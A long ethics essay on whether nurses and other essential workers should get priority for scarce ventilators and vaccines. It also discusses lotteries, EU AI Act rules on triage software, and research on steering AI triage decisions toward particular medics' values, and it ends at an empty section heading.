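Kamm has also argued that people should use a medical resource for the purpose it was designed for. Persad and du Toit reply with the example of thalidomide, which doctors first prescribed as a sedative and later found useful against cancer. Her view seems to count against giving it to cancer patients. Describing the drug's purpose more broadly, as promoting health, avoids that result but weakens the objection to giving workers priority. If a ventilator is for saving lives rather than for helping one patient breathe, the lives a nurse would save after recovering seem to count toward its purpose.

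Brock's more practical worry is that once planners count effects on other people, they have no obvious place to stop, and their estimates become less reliable the further they look. Persad and du Toit compare ignoring those effects to polling one classroom because a national vote is hard to organise, which gives an easy result but measures the wrong thing. du Toit and Millum agree that speculative projections are a bad basis for decisions, but they expect planners to collect better data if indirect benefits count. That may be a good answer for a health ministry with years to plan, but it is less help to a triage team that has to choose between two patients immediately.

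Indirect benefits could count without every contribution to society counting. Du Toit and Millum leave open whether economic gains, or tiny benefits spread over a whole population, should have any weight in health care. On a strict version of their view, a life the nurse saves could count because it is the same kind of benefit as the life at stake in intensive care, but a businessman's contribution to the economy might not. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still reject almost everything on the Seattle committee's list.

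Persad and du Toit go further and would not give benefits outside health a lower priority either. They quote two philosophers, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen, who think health policy should not generally neglect the unemployed in order to treat productive people better. Health care often does more to preserve a person's opportunities than a modest extra income does. But the two philosophers also hold that basic education can matter as much as health, so on this view a teacher's work might count too. Persad and du Toit recognise that citizens disagree about the value of such benefits, and suggest reducing the disagreement by concentrating on things almost everyone wants or needs, such as income, food, shelter and basic schooling. Even so, someone would have to compare a teacher's work with a nurse's, which is closer to judging social worth than counting lives is.

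### Keeping staff at work

The incentive argument is about workers who are still healthy. Some nurses and therapists may stay home because they fear infection, and Emanuel and colleagues suggest that giving them priority may persuade some to come to work. They cite a 2008 survey that asked hospital staff whether they would come to work during an avian influenza pandemic.

Unlike the multiplier effect, this argument can hold even though many ventilated workers won't return to work in time. Even if the nurse never works again, giving her the ventilator shows her colleagues that the hospital keeps its promises, and other patients benefit from the shifts those colleagues agree to work.

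A promise of priority can encourage staff to come in only if they know about it before they decide. Hospitals that shared their ventilator policies only in confidence could not have influenced many people. The promise may also be worth little to a healthy nurse, who will probably never need a ventilator and might care more about getting a new mask for each shift. Emanuel and colleagues say only that priority "may" discourage absenteeism, and they don't estimate how many shifts it would save.

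With vaccines, workers benefit whether or not they fall ill, so the incentive should be stronger. In *Why should HCWs receive priority access to vaccines in a pandemic?*, Symons, Matthews and Tobin (2021) say that vaccination also makes staff feel safer working together and patients feel safer coming to hospital. They consider patients' confidence important because of growing evidence that fear was keeping patients away from hospitals.

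The incentive and reciprocity arguments can favour different people. A hospital has less need to offer priority as an incentive to a nurse it can order onto an infectious ward, but Persad and colleagues found claims to repayment like hers especially strong.

### Repaying people for the risk they took

Emanuel and colleagues extend reciprocity beyond health workers to people who take part in vaccine and treatment trials. These volunteers accept a risk that helps future patients, and rewarding them should encourage others to join. But taking part should count only as a tie-breaker between patients with similar prognoses.

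The paper's summary of its four values similarly limits the reward for health workers' past contributions, which should count only when other factors are equal. It sets no such limit on priority for workers who will be useful in future. The difference matters for a nurse who needs a ventilator and is unlikely to return to work. Under the summary, reciprocity would put her ahead of the bookkeeper only in a tie, but under the paper's second recommendation, workers like her should go first.

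Emanuel and Persad, who helped write the 2020 article, returned to the question in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources* (2023). They list reciprocity separately from instrumental value, whereas the earlier article combined the two. They no longer treat usefulness as valuable in itself, since its importance comes from the harm it prevents. They observe that reciprocity has mostly been used to choose between similar candidates rather than to override other values, but they think it might deserve more weight if a pandemic put health workers at much higher absolute risk.

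Emanuel and Persad also mention organ transplantation, where past donors and people who have pledged to donate have received priority. Someone who donated a kidney and now needs one has a claim based on what she did, whatever she does next. Social usefulness is more controversial in transplantation. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* accepts it as a reason to give front-line staff vaccines and protective equipment in a pandemic, but finds it problematic for transplants because all people have equal moral worth. A transplant service could therefore reward donors without ranking anyone by usefulness.

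The comparison with living kidney donors only partly supports the nurse's claim to priority. A donor has certainly given something up, and a surgeon's records can prove it. The nurse accepted a risk that may not have harmed her, and she was paid for her work. Her claim looks most like the donor's if she caught the infection while caring for a patient.

Writing about vaccines, Symons and colleagues examine several versions of the debt to health workers. In one version, health workers deserve priority because healing the sick is morally good work and they made sacrifices to train for a profession that serves society. But a dermatologist who saw no infected patients also spent years training for socially valuable work, so if front-line staff have a better claim, it must be because of the danger they faced.

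Another version treats priority as compensation for that danger. Symons and colleagues quote the ethicist Marcel Verweij, who would give health workers only enough priority to make their risk similar to other citizens', which limits how much they are owed. Symons and colleagues also cite a study of British and American data in which front-line health workers were at least three times as likely as the general community to report a positive COVID-19 test, after allowing for other risk factors. Early vaccination and good masks reduce that risk directly. Priority for a ventilator doesn't prevent infection, but it could compensate for some of the extra danger.

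Some people object that nurses knew risk was part of the job when they signed up. Symons and colleagues answer that nobody could reasonably have foreseen COVID-19 when choosing a career. They count only four comparable pandemics between 1918 and COVID-19: influenza in 1957, 1968 and 2009, and HIV from the early 1980s. A health worker might therefore expect one such pandemic in a career.

That is not a very good answer, because people can foresee a danger that they can expect once in a career. By this count, a nurse who started work in 1980 had seen two such pandemics before COVID-19. The answer is weaker still for anyone who has qualified since 2020. The shortage of protective equipment is a better answer. Emanuel and colleagues report that American guidance told hospitals how to reuse single-use masks, and the study that Symons and colleagues cite linked reused or inadequate equipment to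 more infections. A nurse who agreed to treat infectious patients may not have agreed to do so without proper equipment.

Symons and colleagues conclude that health workers should get vaccines early, both because of what society owes them and because of the consequences. The case is strongest for staff who look after infected patients directly. Symons and colleagues don't think society owes a hospital administrator more than it owes an administrator elsewhere, even though she may face a moderate risk. They also accept that perhaps the elderly should go first if a country could vaccinate everyone within about two months.

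### Why not cleaners and bus drivers?

If nurses deserve priority because they took risks, other people seem to deserve it too. Cleaners disinfected the rooms of infected patients, and bus drivers spent whole shifts near passengers who might have been infectious. Symons and colleagues quote a group of bioethicists who asked why health workers should come before cashiers.

Symons and colleagues largely accept this objection. They argue that other essential workers should also have priority if evidence shows that they face a similar risk, since justice requires treating like cases alike. Reciprocity therefore remains a reason for priority, but it covers a much larger group. The University of Pittsburgh took this broader view in 2021, when it gave bus drivers and grocery clerks the same point as nurses.

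A bus driver may even have a stronger claim than a nurse to priority in return for the risk. Nurses could expect to meet infectious patients at some point, but hardly anyone becomes a bus driver with an epidemic in mind. The objection that "this is what they signed up for" is therefore much less convincing for drivers.

The nurse comes before the driver because of her effect on other patients. Symons and colleagues rely on consequences to explain why health workers should still come first. Without enough intensive care nurses, patients die, and a replacement takes years to train. A missing bus driver causes less harm and can usually be replaced sooner. This reasoning supports giving the nurse priority for a vaccine, but not for a ventilator if she will be too ill to work for the rest of the epidemic. In that case she and the driver have much the same claim, and a hospital needs some other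 reason to favour her.

Giving priority to a larger group also revives New York's objection that too few ventilators would be left for everyone else. One answer is to give everyone who took serious risks priority only as a tie-breaker, and to reserve any stronger priority for the few workers whose absence would lead to deaths.

Wang thinks that preventing harm, usefulness and reciprocity reinforce each other as reasons to give health and essential workers priority for vaccines. That seems right for a nurse on a COVID-19 ward. But Wang's list of essential workers includes teachers, soldiers and people in communications, and the reasons don't all apply equally to them. A telephone engineer who works alone may be very useful without running much risk. Wang also cites a model of a population of 5 million in which vaccinating essential workers sooner prevented more than 600 deaths. That supports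 vaccinating these workers early as a group, regardless of what society owes each of them.

### What this means for an AI system

Suppose an AI system has to allocate the single dose in du Toit and Millum's example, and its designers have withheld the patients' occupations. The two patients are otherwise identical, so the system picks one at random. Counting the surgeon's five future patients, seven lives are at stake. A random choice saves three and a half of them on average, while giving the dose to the surgeon saves six. If a role does predict lives saved, a system that ignores it lets people die who could have lived. Their deaths are easy to overlook because the system's records don't list them as patients who went without treatment.

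But a job title is only a clue to what someone will do. To apply the multiplier argument properly, the system would also need to estimate whether the nurse will recover, how soon she could work, and whether anyone could replace her in the meantime. If it favoured a nurse who could not return in time, it would need another justification, such as reciprocity. Otherwise, it would be treating nurses as worth more than other people.

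The incentive argument supports a narrower use of AI. A promise of priority can keep staff at work only if they know about it beforehand, so a hospital would have to publish the rule and use software that applied it reliably. An AI model that quietly favoured nurses by its own judgement might save a nurse's life, but it would give her colleagues no added reason to come to work.

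## The case for giving everyone equal weight

People who would give everyone equal weight think that the nurse and the bookkeeper should have the same chance of getting the ventilator. Most would still rank patients on medical grounds, so a patient who was clearly more likely to survive would go first. But these two are equally sick, and on this view the nurse's job is no reason to prefer her, so the hospital should toss a coin.

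### Drawing lots

The theologian Paul Ramsey defended random selection in *The Patient as Person* (1970). He argued that when doctors cannot save everyone, people should "stand aside as far as possible" from choosing who lives (passage reproduced on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). He held that life is not a value anyone can trade, so nobody may barter one person's worth against another's. He also argued that nobody knows how to estimate a person's social worth.

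The point about estimating worth counts against the Seattle committee, but a hospital can find out that a patient is an intensive care nurse without estimating her worth. The point about bartering is more fundamental, though someone can refuse to compare the worth of two lives and still prefer saving six people to saving one.

James Childress took a similar view in his 1970 paper "Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?", which proposed that doctors first decide which patients are medically suitable and then choose among them at random. He thought that ranking patients by usefulness reduced them to their social roles. He argued that critics who called a lottery irrational should first consider the human values that might justify it.

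Childress, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, allowed one narrow exception, for a person whose "immediate loss would possibly (even probably) be disastrous". The exception is based on the harm that losing this person would cause, not the good that he or she might do. The only doctor on an island with an epidemic might qualify, but one intensive care nurse out of 200 would not.

A much older version of this idea appears on the same Sefaria page. Under a Talmudic ruling, a captive sage is freed before a captive king, because anyone in Israel is fit to be king but nobody can replace the sage.

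Childress's exception is hard to keep narrow. The deaths of the five people whom du Toit and Millum's surgeon would save are terrible, but probably not a disaster of the kind Childress meant. A supporter of lotteries must then either accept a coin toss between the surgeon and the other patient, even though it saves fewer people on average, or widen the exception until it becomes a general rule about instrumental value.

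Some critics think a lottery is a way to avoid responsibility. Rabbi Walter Wurzburger, whom Sefaria presents alongside Ramsey, wanted people to devise a rational system of priorities, however painful it is to "play God". Fumagalli (2021) makes a related point in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*: whoever chooses a lottery is responsible for that choice. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a hospital that announces its lottery in advance and can explain why it uses one.

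Fumagalli has two better objections. The first is that people's lives can be equally valuable while their claims to a ventilator differ, for example because one person needs it more or would benefit more. The second is that two claims are hardly ever exactly equal, so a lottery that only breaks ties would rarely be used.

Neither objection supports giving the nurse priority unless her job strengthens her claim, and Fumagalli deliberately does not specify what makes one claim stronger than another. How often patients tie also depends on how finely the hospital measures. Ties would be common under the University of Pittsburgh's policy because its risk bands are wide.

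The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness also supports lotteries. He holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital can't divide a ventilator between two patients, but it can give each a chance of getting it that matches the strength of their claim. If the claims are weighted 51 to 49, giving the ventilator to the first patient leaves the second with nothing because of a tiny difference, while a weighted lottery would give the second a 49% chance. At 99 to 1, the weaker claimant would lose only a 1% chance without a lottery, so one is hardly worth holding.

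Fumagalli replies that nobody has said how small a difference must be to justify a lottery, and that a chance of a benefit is not generally a benefit in itself. The second point seems right about a patient who loses the draw and dies. Broome's theory may not lead to equal weight anyway, because if the nurse's job strengthened her claim a little, his lottery would give her a slightly better chance than the bookkeeper.

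A simpler argument for lotteries is that they are impartial. Fumagalli accepts that bias is a serious problem but points out that it can enter earlier, when someone decides whether two patients are similar enough for a draw. A doctor who preferred the nurse could find a small medical difference in her favour and avoid the coin toss.

### What a ventilator is for

Du Toit and Millum answer Frances Kamm's objection that favouring useful people treats the others merely as means, but their answer works less well against her other argument, which is about fairness. Suppose a hospital can either save A, or save B and also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide the matter, because A would lose any chance of survival over something trivial by comparison. She calls this the principle of irrelevant utilities.

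The principle explains why the nurse shouldn't get priority just because her recovery would save the hospital the cost of advertising her post. It applies less well to the patients she might save, since they stand to lose as much as the bookkeeper does.

Dan Brock's *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003) distinguishes two easily confused questions. The "separate spheres" problem is whether health planners should count only health benefits, or also others, such as an employer's gain when fewer workers are off sick. The "indirect benefits" problem is whether they should count only a treatment's direct effects, or also its further effects, such as those on other people. The phrase "separate spheres" comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different goods should be distributed on different grounds. On this view, medical care should go to people because they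 are sick, not because they have money or influence.

Crossing the two questions shows what each restriction would exclude.

| | Benefit to health | Other benefit |
|---|---|---|
| To the patient | The nurse survives | She earns her salary again |
| To other people | She treats patients after recovering | Her employer avoids the cost of replacing her |

A hospital that respects separate spheres ignores the right-hand column, so it doesn't count the Seattle businessman's firm or a teacher's lessons. But the patients whom the nurse would treat are in the left-hand column. Separate spheres is therefore a good reason to ignore most jobs, but it can't by itself justify ignoring the nurse's.

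To exclude her as well, a defender of equal weight has to add that only people who need a ventilator have a claim to one. On this view, the nurse's future patients can demand that the hospital staff its wards properly, but they have no claim on this machine. The position is coherent and fits how doctors usually think about the patient in front of them. However, it gives no weight to other people who will die as a result of the decision, such as the sick child in du Toit and Millum's example whose parent needs the drug.

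### Chen and colleagues' argument

Chen and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021, rely less on general theory. They consider a hospital that has one ventilator left and two or more patients who need it, or that has none left and must decide whether to move one from one patient to another. They start from the common moral commitment to value each life equally, then ask whether the nurse's usefulness or past sacrifice is a good enough reason to override it.

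They adopt Childress's test for usefulness and think that health workers on ventilators usually fail it, mainly because the workers would recover too slowly. A long pandemic gives a nurse more time to return to work, but it also gives hospitals more time to buy equipment and train staff, so they should depend less on any one nurse. This answer is reasonable for hospitals that have used the time well, but not much help to others.

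Chen and colleagues say that reciprocity should give people a return that fits their sacrifice. Kidney donors who get priority for a transplant receive the same thing they gave up, which is not true of nurses who get priority for a ventilator. They admit that the return need not always match the sacrifice so closely. They also argue that health workers' sacrifices were not unique, citing a study of hospital staff in which cleaners seemed to be at higher risk of infection than bedside clinicians, and intensive care staff had the lowest risk. If the return should be proportional to the risk, intensive care nurses may have one of the weaker claims among hospital staff.

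Chen and colleagues noticed that some of their colleagues who could not defend the argument from usefulness turned to reciprocity or added it. A third argument combines the two by treating priority as a gesture of thanks that might keep staff from leaving. Health workers are fairly young and healthy, so hospitals would rarely have to give them priority in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a poll from early 2021 in which three in ten American health workers had considered leaving health care. These workers complained about short staffing, poor preparation and a public that would not take precautions. There was no evidence that priority for a ventilator would have addressed any of these complaints.

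Chen and colleagues then argue that combining these reasons comes close to judging a person's social worth. Considering together what the nurse will do, what she has done and how much the hospital wants to keep her starts to become a judgement of her whole life.

This is the least convincing step. A hospital can ask whether a patient works in intensive care and whether she caught the infection there without asking what kind of person she is. The Seattle committee wanted to know about schooling and church attendance, but the combined argument doesn't require that information. Chen and colleagues do have a point that people who offer a new reason each time the last one fails probably started with their conclusion.

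Another worry is that giving priority by job would be unfair to people without a qualifying job. Someone who did essential work in a pandemic's first wave may have lost the job by the second, and volunteers at food banks and homeless shelters never had a job title. Some patients never had a fair chance of getting such work. Chen and colleagues ask readers to imagine a hospital choosing a physician who has had many privileges over an equally sick patient who has had none.

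Their next objection is that health workers promise to put patients first, and a hospital that favours its own staff breaks that promise, even if it does so only to break ties. One could reply that a nurse on a ventilator is a patient too, so "patients first" does not decide between her and the bookkeeper. The objection is stronger as one about conflicts of interest, because health workers wrote most of these rules and would have applied them. It would be much weaker if the public had written the rules.

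The same conflict of interest leads to distrust. Chen and colleagues think a policy favouring staff could damage trust once people learned of it, even if the hospital never used it. Some health workers might also feel betrayed by the colleagues who wrote the policy on their behalf.

Comments on *Prioritize Health Care Workers for Ventilators?*, an earlier Hastings Center essay by three of the same writers, show how such distrust could start. Douglas White, who helped write the University of Pittsburgh's policy, commented that the three had misunderstood it. He said it also favoured other essential workers, such as bus drivers, and apologised for the imprecise wording. The three replied that they had not found this in the ventilator policy, which recommended priority for people "vital to the acute care response". White's clarification weakens the charge that Pittsburgh favoured its own staff.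 But if three specialists in medical ethics read the policy as a privilege for hospital workers, patients' families could easily have read it the same way.

Shepherd, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The ethical pitfalls of prioritising healthcare workers for ventilators during Covid-19*, describe a planning group of more than 20 people at their own medical centre that decided, with little disagreement, against priority for any essential workers. Such priority "did not feel right" to the group. Other hospital committees in the region decided differently.

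### Why vaccines might be different

Chen and colleagues think there is a strong case for giving health workers priority for vaccines and protective equipment, although disputes over the vaccine roll-out had made them less sure of it. *In Defense of Instrumental Value* (2021), a published response, challenges them to explain why putting a nurse first for a ventilator because of her job denies the equal value of lives if putting her first for a vaccine does not. It accepts their conclusion about ventilators, but argues that priority for preventive measures is consistent with valuing everyone equally, so long as the aim is to save the most lives.

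Chen and colleagues answer that allocating ventilators differs from allocating vaccines. It determines whether a person gets one at all, not just when. A ventilator also rescues someone already in danger, while a vaccine reduces a risk.

Giving some people priority can affect whether others get help at all, as well as when, because some people die while they wait. Suppose 100,000 older people get their vaccine four weeks later because essential workers went first. If 1% of them catch the virus in those weeks and 5% of those infected die, the delay causes up to 50 deaths, depending on how well the vaccine works. These numbers are invented, but real vaccine queues worked the same way.

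The distinction between delaying a vaccine and withholding a ventilator still matters. Each of the 100,000 people who waited for a vaccine ran an extra risk of at most 1 in 2,000, whereas the bookkeeper who loses the ventilator will almost certainly die. People waiting for a vaccine may also get something in return, such as a hospital that stays open and carers who are less likely to infect them, while the bookkeeper gets nothing.

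But these differences are in how large the loss is and how many people share it. They make priority for a ventilator harder to justify, but they don't show that it treats the nurse's life as more valuable. If a hospital chose her only because several other people would otherwise die, it could still count every life equally, just as the response says of vaccines.

Chen and colleagues come close to accepting this. They say that anyone who calls a worker irreplaceable carries a "very heavy burden of proof", and they adopt Childress's exception. If counting a role always denied equal worth, no amount of proof could justify it. Unlike their case against reciprocity, their case against favoring people for their usefulness therefore depends on how rarely a worker on a ventilator could return in time to prevent a disaster.

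### Consistency and impartiality

Cheung and Parent take no firm position on whether health workers may have priority, but they object to how hospitals justified that priority. Their shorter piece, *Prioritizing trust and consistency when allocating ventilators* (2020), compares rationing to a sporting match, where the losers can accept the score if everyone followed the rules.

American hospitals often began their ventilator policies with a list of ethical principles, most commonly justice, transparency, stewardship of resources, the duty to care, and the duty to prevent unnecessary loss of life. Hospitals that favoured health workers mostly justified this by reciprocity or usefulness, neither of which was among these five. Many hospitals also kept their policies secret, which was hard to reconcile with transparency.

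Cheung and Parent think that reciprocity conflicts with the duty to care, which requires staff to accept some risk and not to abandon their patients. If staff owe this to patients, it is odd for them to demand a reward for it, particularly if the reward is a ventilator that another patient must then go without. Cheung and Parent grant that some staff go beyond their duty. A critic could add that societies often reward people for doing their duty, as when they give soldiers medals and pensions. But giving a soldier a medal does not require anyone else to go without one.

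The charge of inconsistency works less well against usefulness, because the multiplier argument is based on preventing unnecessary loss of life, which is one of the five principles. Cheung and Parent would prefer to justify any priority by stewardship, which would let a hospital favour certain workers, not necessarily doctors or nurses, once they had become scarce. This is very close to instrumental value. The main difference is that the hospital would wait for a shortage before deciding which jobs mattered.

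A hospital could also fix the inconsistency by adding reciprocity to its list of principles, as Cheung and Parent acknowledge. The argument from consistency therefore shows only that many hospitals had not explained why jobs should count, not that jobs should be ignored.

Rhodes also objects to giving people priority for past service, as Emanuel and colleagues' scheme does. She appeals to medicine's commitment to "non-judgmental regard", under which doctors treat injured terrorists and drunk drivers as well as their victims. If doctors must disregard a patient's past crimes, it is hard to see why they should reward past service. This is a better argument against reciprocity than the claim that nurses' sacrifices were not unique, because it would apply even if those sacrifices were unique.

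But Rhodes only partly agrees with those who would ignore jobs. She accepts priority for health workers when treating them lets them keep preventing deaths, and she wants them first in line for any effective treatment or vaccine. The nurse would go ahead of the bookkeeper if she could return to work in time, but her past work would give her no priority.

Rhodes also rejects the aim of maximising benefits. She understands triage as withholding the scarce resource from the few patients least likely to survive and trying to treat everyone else, starting with the most urgent. She doubts that a patient with eleven months to live deserves a ventilator less than one with twelve.

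Her main example is the 2004 flu vaccine shortage in the United States, when health departments gave priority to groups including health workers, the elderly and people with weak immune systems. She says that a policy of maximising benefits would have favoured healthy young people instead. That does not follow, because such a policy would count the benefit the vaccine adds, which may be greater for an 80-year-old at high risk than for a healthy 20-year-old who would almost certainly survive without it. Her doubt about small differences is sounder, and it matters a good deal for software.

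### An AI system that draws lots

An AI system built on the equal-weight view would rank patients on medical grounds and draw lots between those who tied. Deciding what counts as a tie is difficult, because a program can put a nurse's risk of dying at 30.2% and a bookkeeper's at 30.6%. If it treats that as a real difference, patients will almost never tie, and the lottery will rarely be used.

The designers therefore have to choose how large a difference should count. They can calculate how many more people would die if the program tossed a coin instead of choosing the patient with the better chance. Suppose that neither patient will survive without the ventilator, and that with it they have chances p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is higher. Choosing the first patient saves p₁ lives on average. A coin toss saves (p₁ + p₂)/2, which is (p₁ − p₂)/2 fewer. With chances of 80% and 40%, the difference is 0.2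 lives, or one extra death in every five such decisions. With chances of 71% and 69%, it is 0.01, or one extra death in a hundred. If the program's estimates are off by several percentage points, tossing a coin in the second case may cause no extra deaths.

Some egalitarians would use a lottery much more often. Waring's *Medical Benefit and the Human Lottery* (2004) proposes a minimum prognosis and then a lottery among everyone who meets it, even if some have a much better prognosis than others. Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, summarises an article about an Australian guideline, led by the bioethicist Angus Dawson, that rejected strict formulas in favour of a form of lottery with equal chances for each patient. According to the summary, a random system may use scarce resources less efficiently. The formula above shows that this loss of efficiency is large when patients' prognoses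 are far apart.

The system should also have no information about who is a nurse. Fumagalli mentions procedures that hide clinically irrelevant information about race and wealth from the people who decide, and a hospital could hide occupation the same way. It would have to remove the patient's job from the free-text notes as well as the form. A job is occasionally medically relevant, as with a miner's damaged lungs, but the clinician can then enter the diagnosis without the job.

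The draw should use an ordinary random number generator and leave a record that the family can check. A language model told to "pick one at random" may favour the first name on the list, or the nurse if its input includes her job. The model also shouldn't decide whether a patient falls under Childress's exception, because that is the kind of judgement the lottery is meant to prevent. People would need to name any irreplaceable workers beforehand and say why.

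Software can also rank patients again every hour, which a committee is unlikely to do. If the bookkeeper was already on the ventilator when the nurse arrived, a system that gave weight to jobs might recommend moving it to the nurse. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject making any patient give up a ventilator because someone else is a health worker.

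## Who should set the weights when an AI system allocates

Someone can accept that a hospital committee may give nurses priority and still object when an AI system does the same. The committee's members can be identified, they can explain their decision to the family of a patient who was passed over, and the hospital can replace them if they choose badly. People disagree about where an AI system should get its weights. It could apply only rules that an accountable body has publicly adopted. It could copy the values of the clinician whose decision it takes over. It could ignore people's roles unless it is told to consider them, or it could use its own judgement, as a good professional would.

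An example with three patients shows how much this matters. All are 45, and all will die without the hospital's last free ventilator. With it, a bookkeeper has a 30% risk of dying, a bus driver 45%, and an intensive care nurse 55%. The nurse works at the same hospital and caught the infection on the ward, and her doctors expect her to be off work for a year.

### Following a rule adopted in public

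The people who wrote the policy make every value choice, and a system of this kind does the arithmetic. Suppose the hospital has adopted the University of Pittsburgh's 2021 rule. The bookkeeper and the driver both start with 2 points and the nurse with 3. The driver and the nurse each lose a point for their jobs, so the driver comes first with 1 point, and the nurse and the bookkeeper tie with 2.

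The bookkeeper had the best chance of surviving, so his family may well be angry. The main attraction of the approach is that they know which committee to blame, and the committee can change the rule for the next patient. The physician Arthur Lazarus wants the same for transplants. In *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* (2026), he accepts that algorithms can rank candidates fast but insists that allocation stay accountable to people.

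European law limits some of the weights an AI system can use. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and the ban has applied since February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Article 5(1)(c) covers systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A system that allocated dialysis as the Seattle committee did, with credit for church attendance, could well break this rule. Giving a patient one point for driving a bus during an epidemic probably would not, because the point depends on one fact about his present work rather than a record of how he has lived.

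The Act classifies emergency triage as "high-risk", which means it is legal but regulated. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives as examples AI that prioritizes emergency department patients, AI that divides up limited home-care hours, and AI that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size, age, employment status and location. Employment status and household size come close to social roles, and the Commission treats the housing system as regulated rather than forbidden.

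In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's non-binding draft, the law firm Osborne Clarke says that a supplier of a triage tool can't avoid the high-risk class by having a clinician review the output. It adds that a triage tool that is also a medical device has to meet the rules for both.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover triage systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

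Even then, the Act will not settle who chooses the weights. A supplier will have to document its system, manage the quality of its data, register the system and provide for human oversight. It could meet all these requirements with a weight for nurses that its own engineers had picked. The documentation should at least make that weight easier to find.

An AI system can follow a public rule only if one exists, and in 2020 many American hospitals had no ventilator policy or kept theirs confidential. In such a hospital, the system would have to leave the staff to decide who gets help first, probably when they were most overwhelmed. A public rule can also have effects its writers didn't intend. In December 2020, for example, the vaccine algorithm at Stanford's hospital passed over most of its trainee doctors.

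### Copying the person whose decision it takes over

If a clinician would otherwise have made the decision, perhaps the system should decide as she would. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the best case for this. They think some people may trust an AI to make high-stakes decisions in their place only if it reasons as they do. In one of their examples, a hospital makes a physician use AI to decide which dying patient gets a kidney. She might well want it to decide as she would when calm and rested.

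The researchers also surveyed 150 Americans. They described three kinds of AI, told participants to assume all three were equally accurate, and asked which they would prefer in each of 16 situations. In five of these, including medical allocation, a clear majority chose the "human-reasoning" AI. But the survey described this AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", which fits a good professional at least as well as a copy of oneself. A more direct question concerned kidney allocation and self-driving cars. Over a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide as they would themselves, given enough time and information.

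Through its *In the Moment* programme, the US military's research agency, DARPA, is studying whether people are more willing to hand high-stakes decisions to AI that shares their priorities. The researchers chose fields where experts disagree and no answer is plainly right. They aim to measure how people differ in such decisions, recreate the pressure of real decisions in virtual reality, build algorithms that match a particular person or group, and develop a theory that predicts when people will delegate.

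In its August 2025 *SBIR* call for proposals, DARPA sought research to support the expansion of "human off the loop" algorithms in areas where decision-makers disagree. These algorithms go beyond giving advice and act without a person supervising each decision.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe the four attributes they used to capture how a medic decides:

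- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with close ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone protects themselves when treating patients is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone goes looking for more casualties, as opposed to treating the ones already found.

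### How the researchers steered the models

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for steering a model's decisions. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each answer showed a high or low level of an attribute. The six attributes at this stage were protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert (much the same as merit focus) and utilitarianism. The researchers steered a model by putting a definition of the attribute and the level they wanted into its instructions, without retraining it.

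Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers combined repeated answers in a vote. They ran each scenario five times with instructions for the level they wanted and five times with instructions for the opposite level. A choice gained a vote each time the model made it at the wanted level and lost one each time at the opposite level. If the model picked patient A four times when told to be fair and three times when told to be unfair, A scored 1. Patient B, picked once and twice respectively, scored −1, so A won.

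Without steering, the best model tested, a version of Llama 2, gave the answer that matched the target level about half the time. Instructions alone raised this to 80% for high levels and 76% for low ones, and the vote raised it to 83% and 86%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and there is little reason to think current models are harder to steer.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a car has injured a thief and someone who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When a short passage in its instructions steered it towards moral desert, the same model treated the other person first because of that person's "moral merit".

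Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a contractor's account of its work on the programme, describes a later design in which the language model only scores each option against the attributes. A separate statistical step then picks one. The system learns a particular person's style from a few examples. This design is easier to check than one that gives only an answer, since someone can look at the scores and see whether affiliation changed the result.

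### What the medics trusted

McVay's team recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. Participants first answered questions that measured their own attributes. They then looked at triage decisions by AI set to resemble them, AI set to differ from them, and an unsteered model, and rated how much they trusted each.

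Participants trusted the AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The link was statistically clear but modest, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI was steered on one attribute and 0.23 when it was steered on several. Closeness therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when the medics had to choose between the aligned AI and the unsteered one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are consistent because people who only slightly prefer one option can still choose it repeatedly when they have to pick.

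It was a forced choice, though, so the 85% does not mean that 85% of medics would give up the decision. (Confusingly, Kitware gives the same figure as DARPA's target for the share of decisions that people should delegate in the programme's second phase, which is about cybersecurity. That is a different measure.)

British researchers ran related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trials covered merit focus (for example, whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first), affiliation focus (for example, whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable), and patients' likely quality and length of life. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory, describes the method but gives no results.

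The British medics first revealed their priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Afterward, they reviewed the decisions of someone described as a lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. The lead medic was an AI set to either match or clash with the participant's priorities, and the researchers disclosed this only after the exercise. Hiding the AI kept opinions about AI out of the answers, which helps isolate the effect of shared values. But a medic who trusts a colleague might not trust the same decisions from a machine.

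### What these attributes leave out

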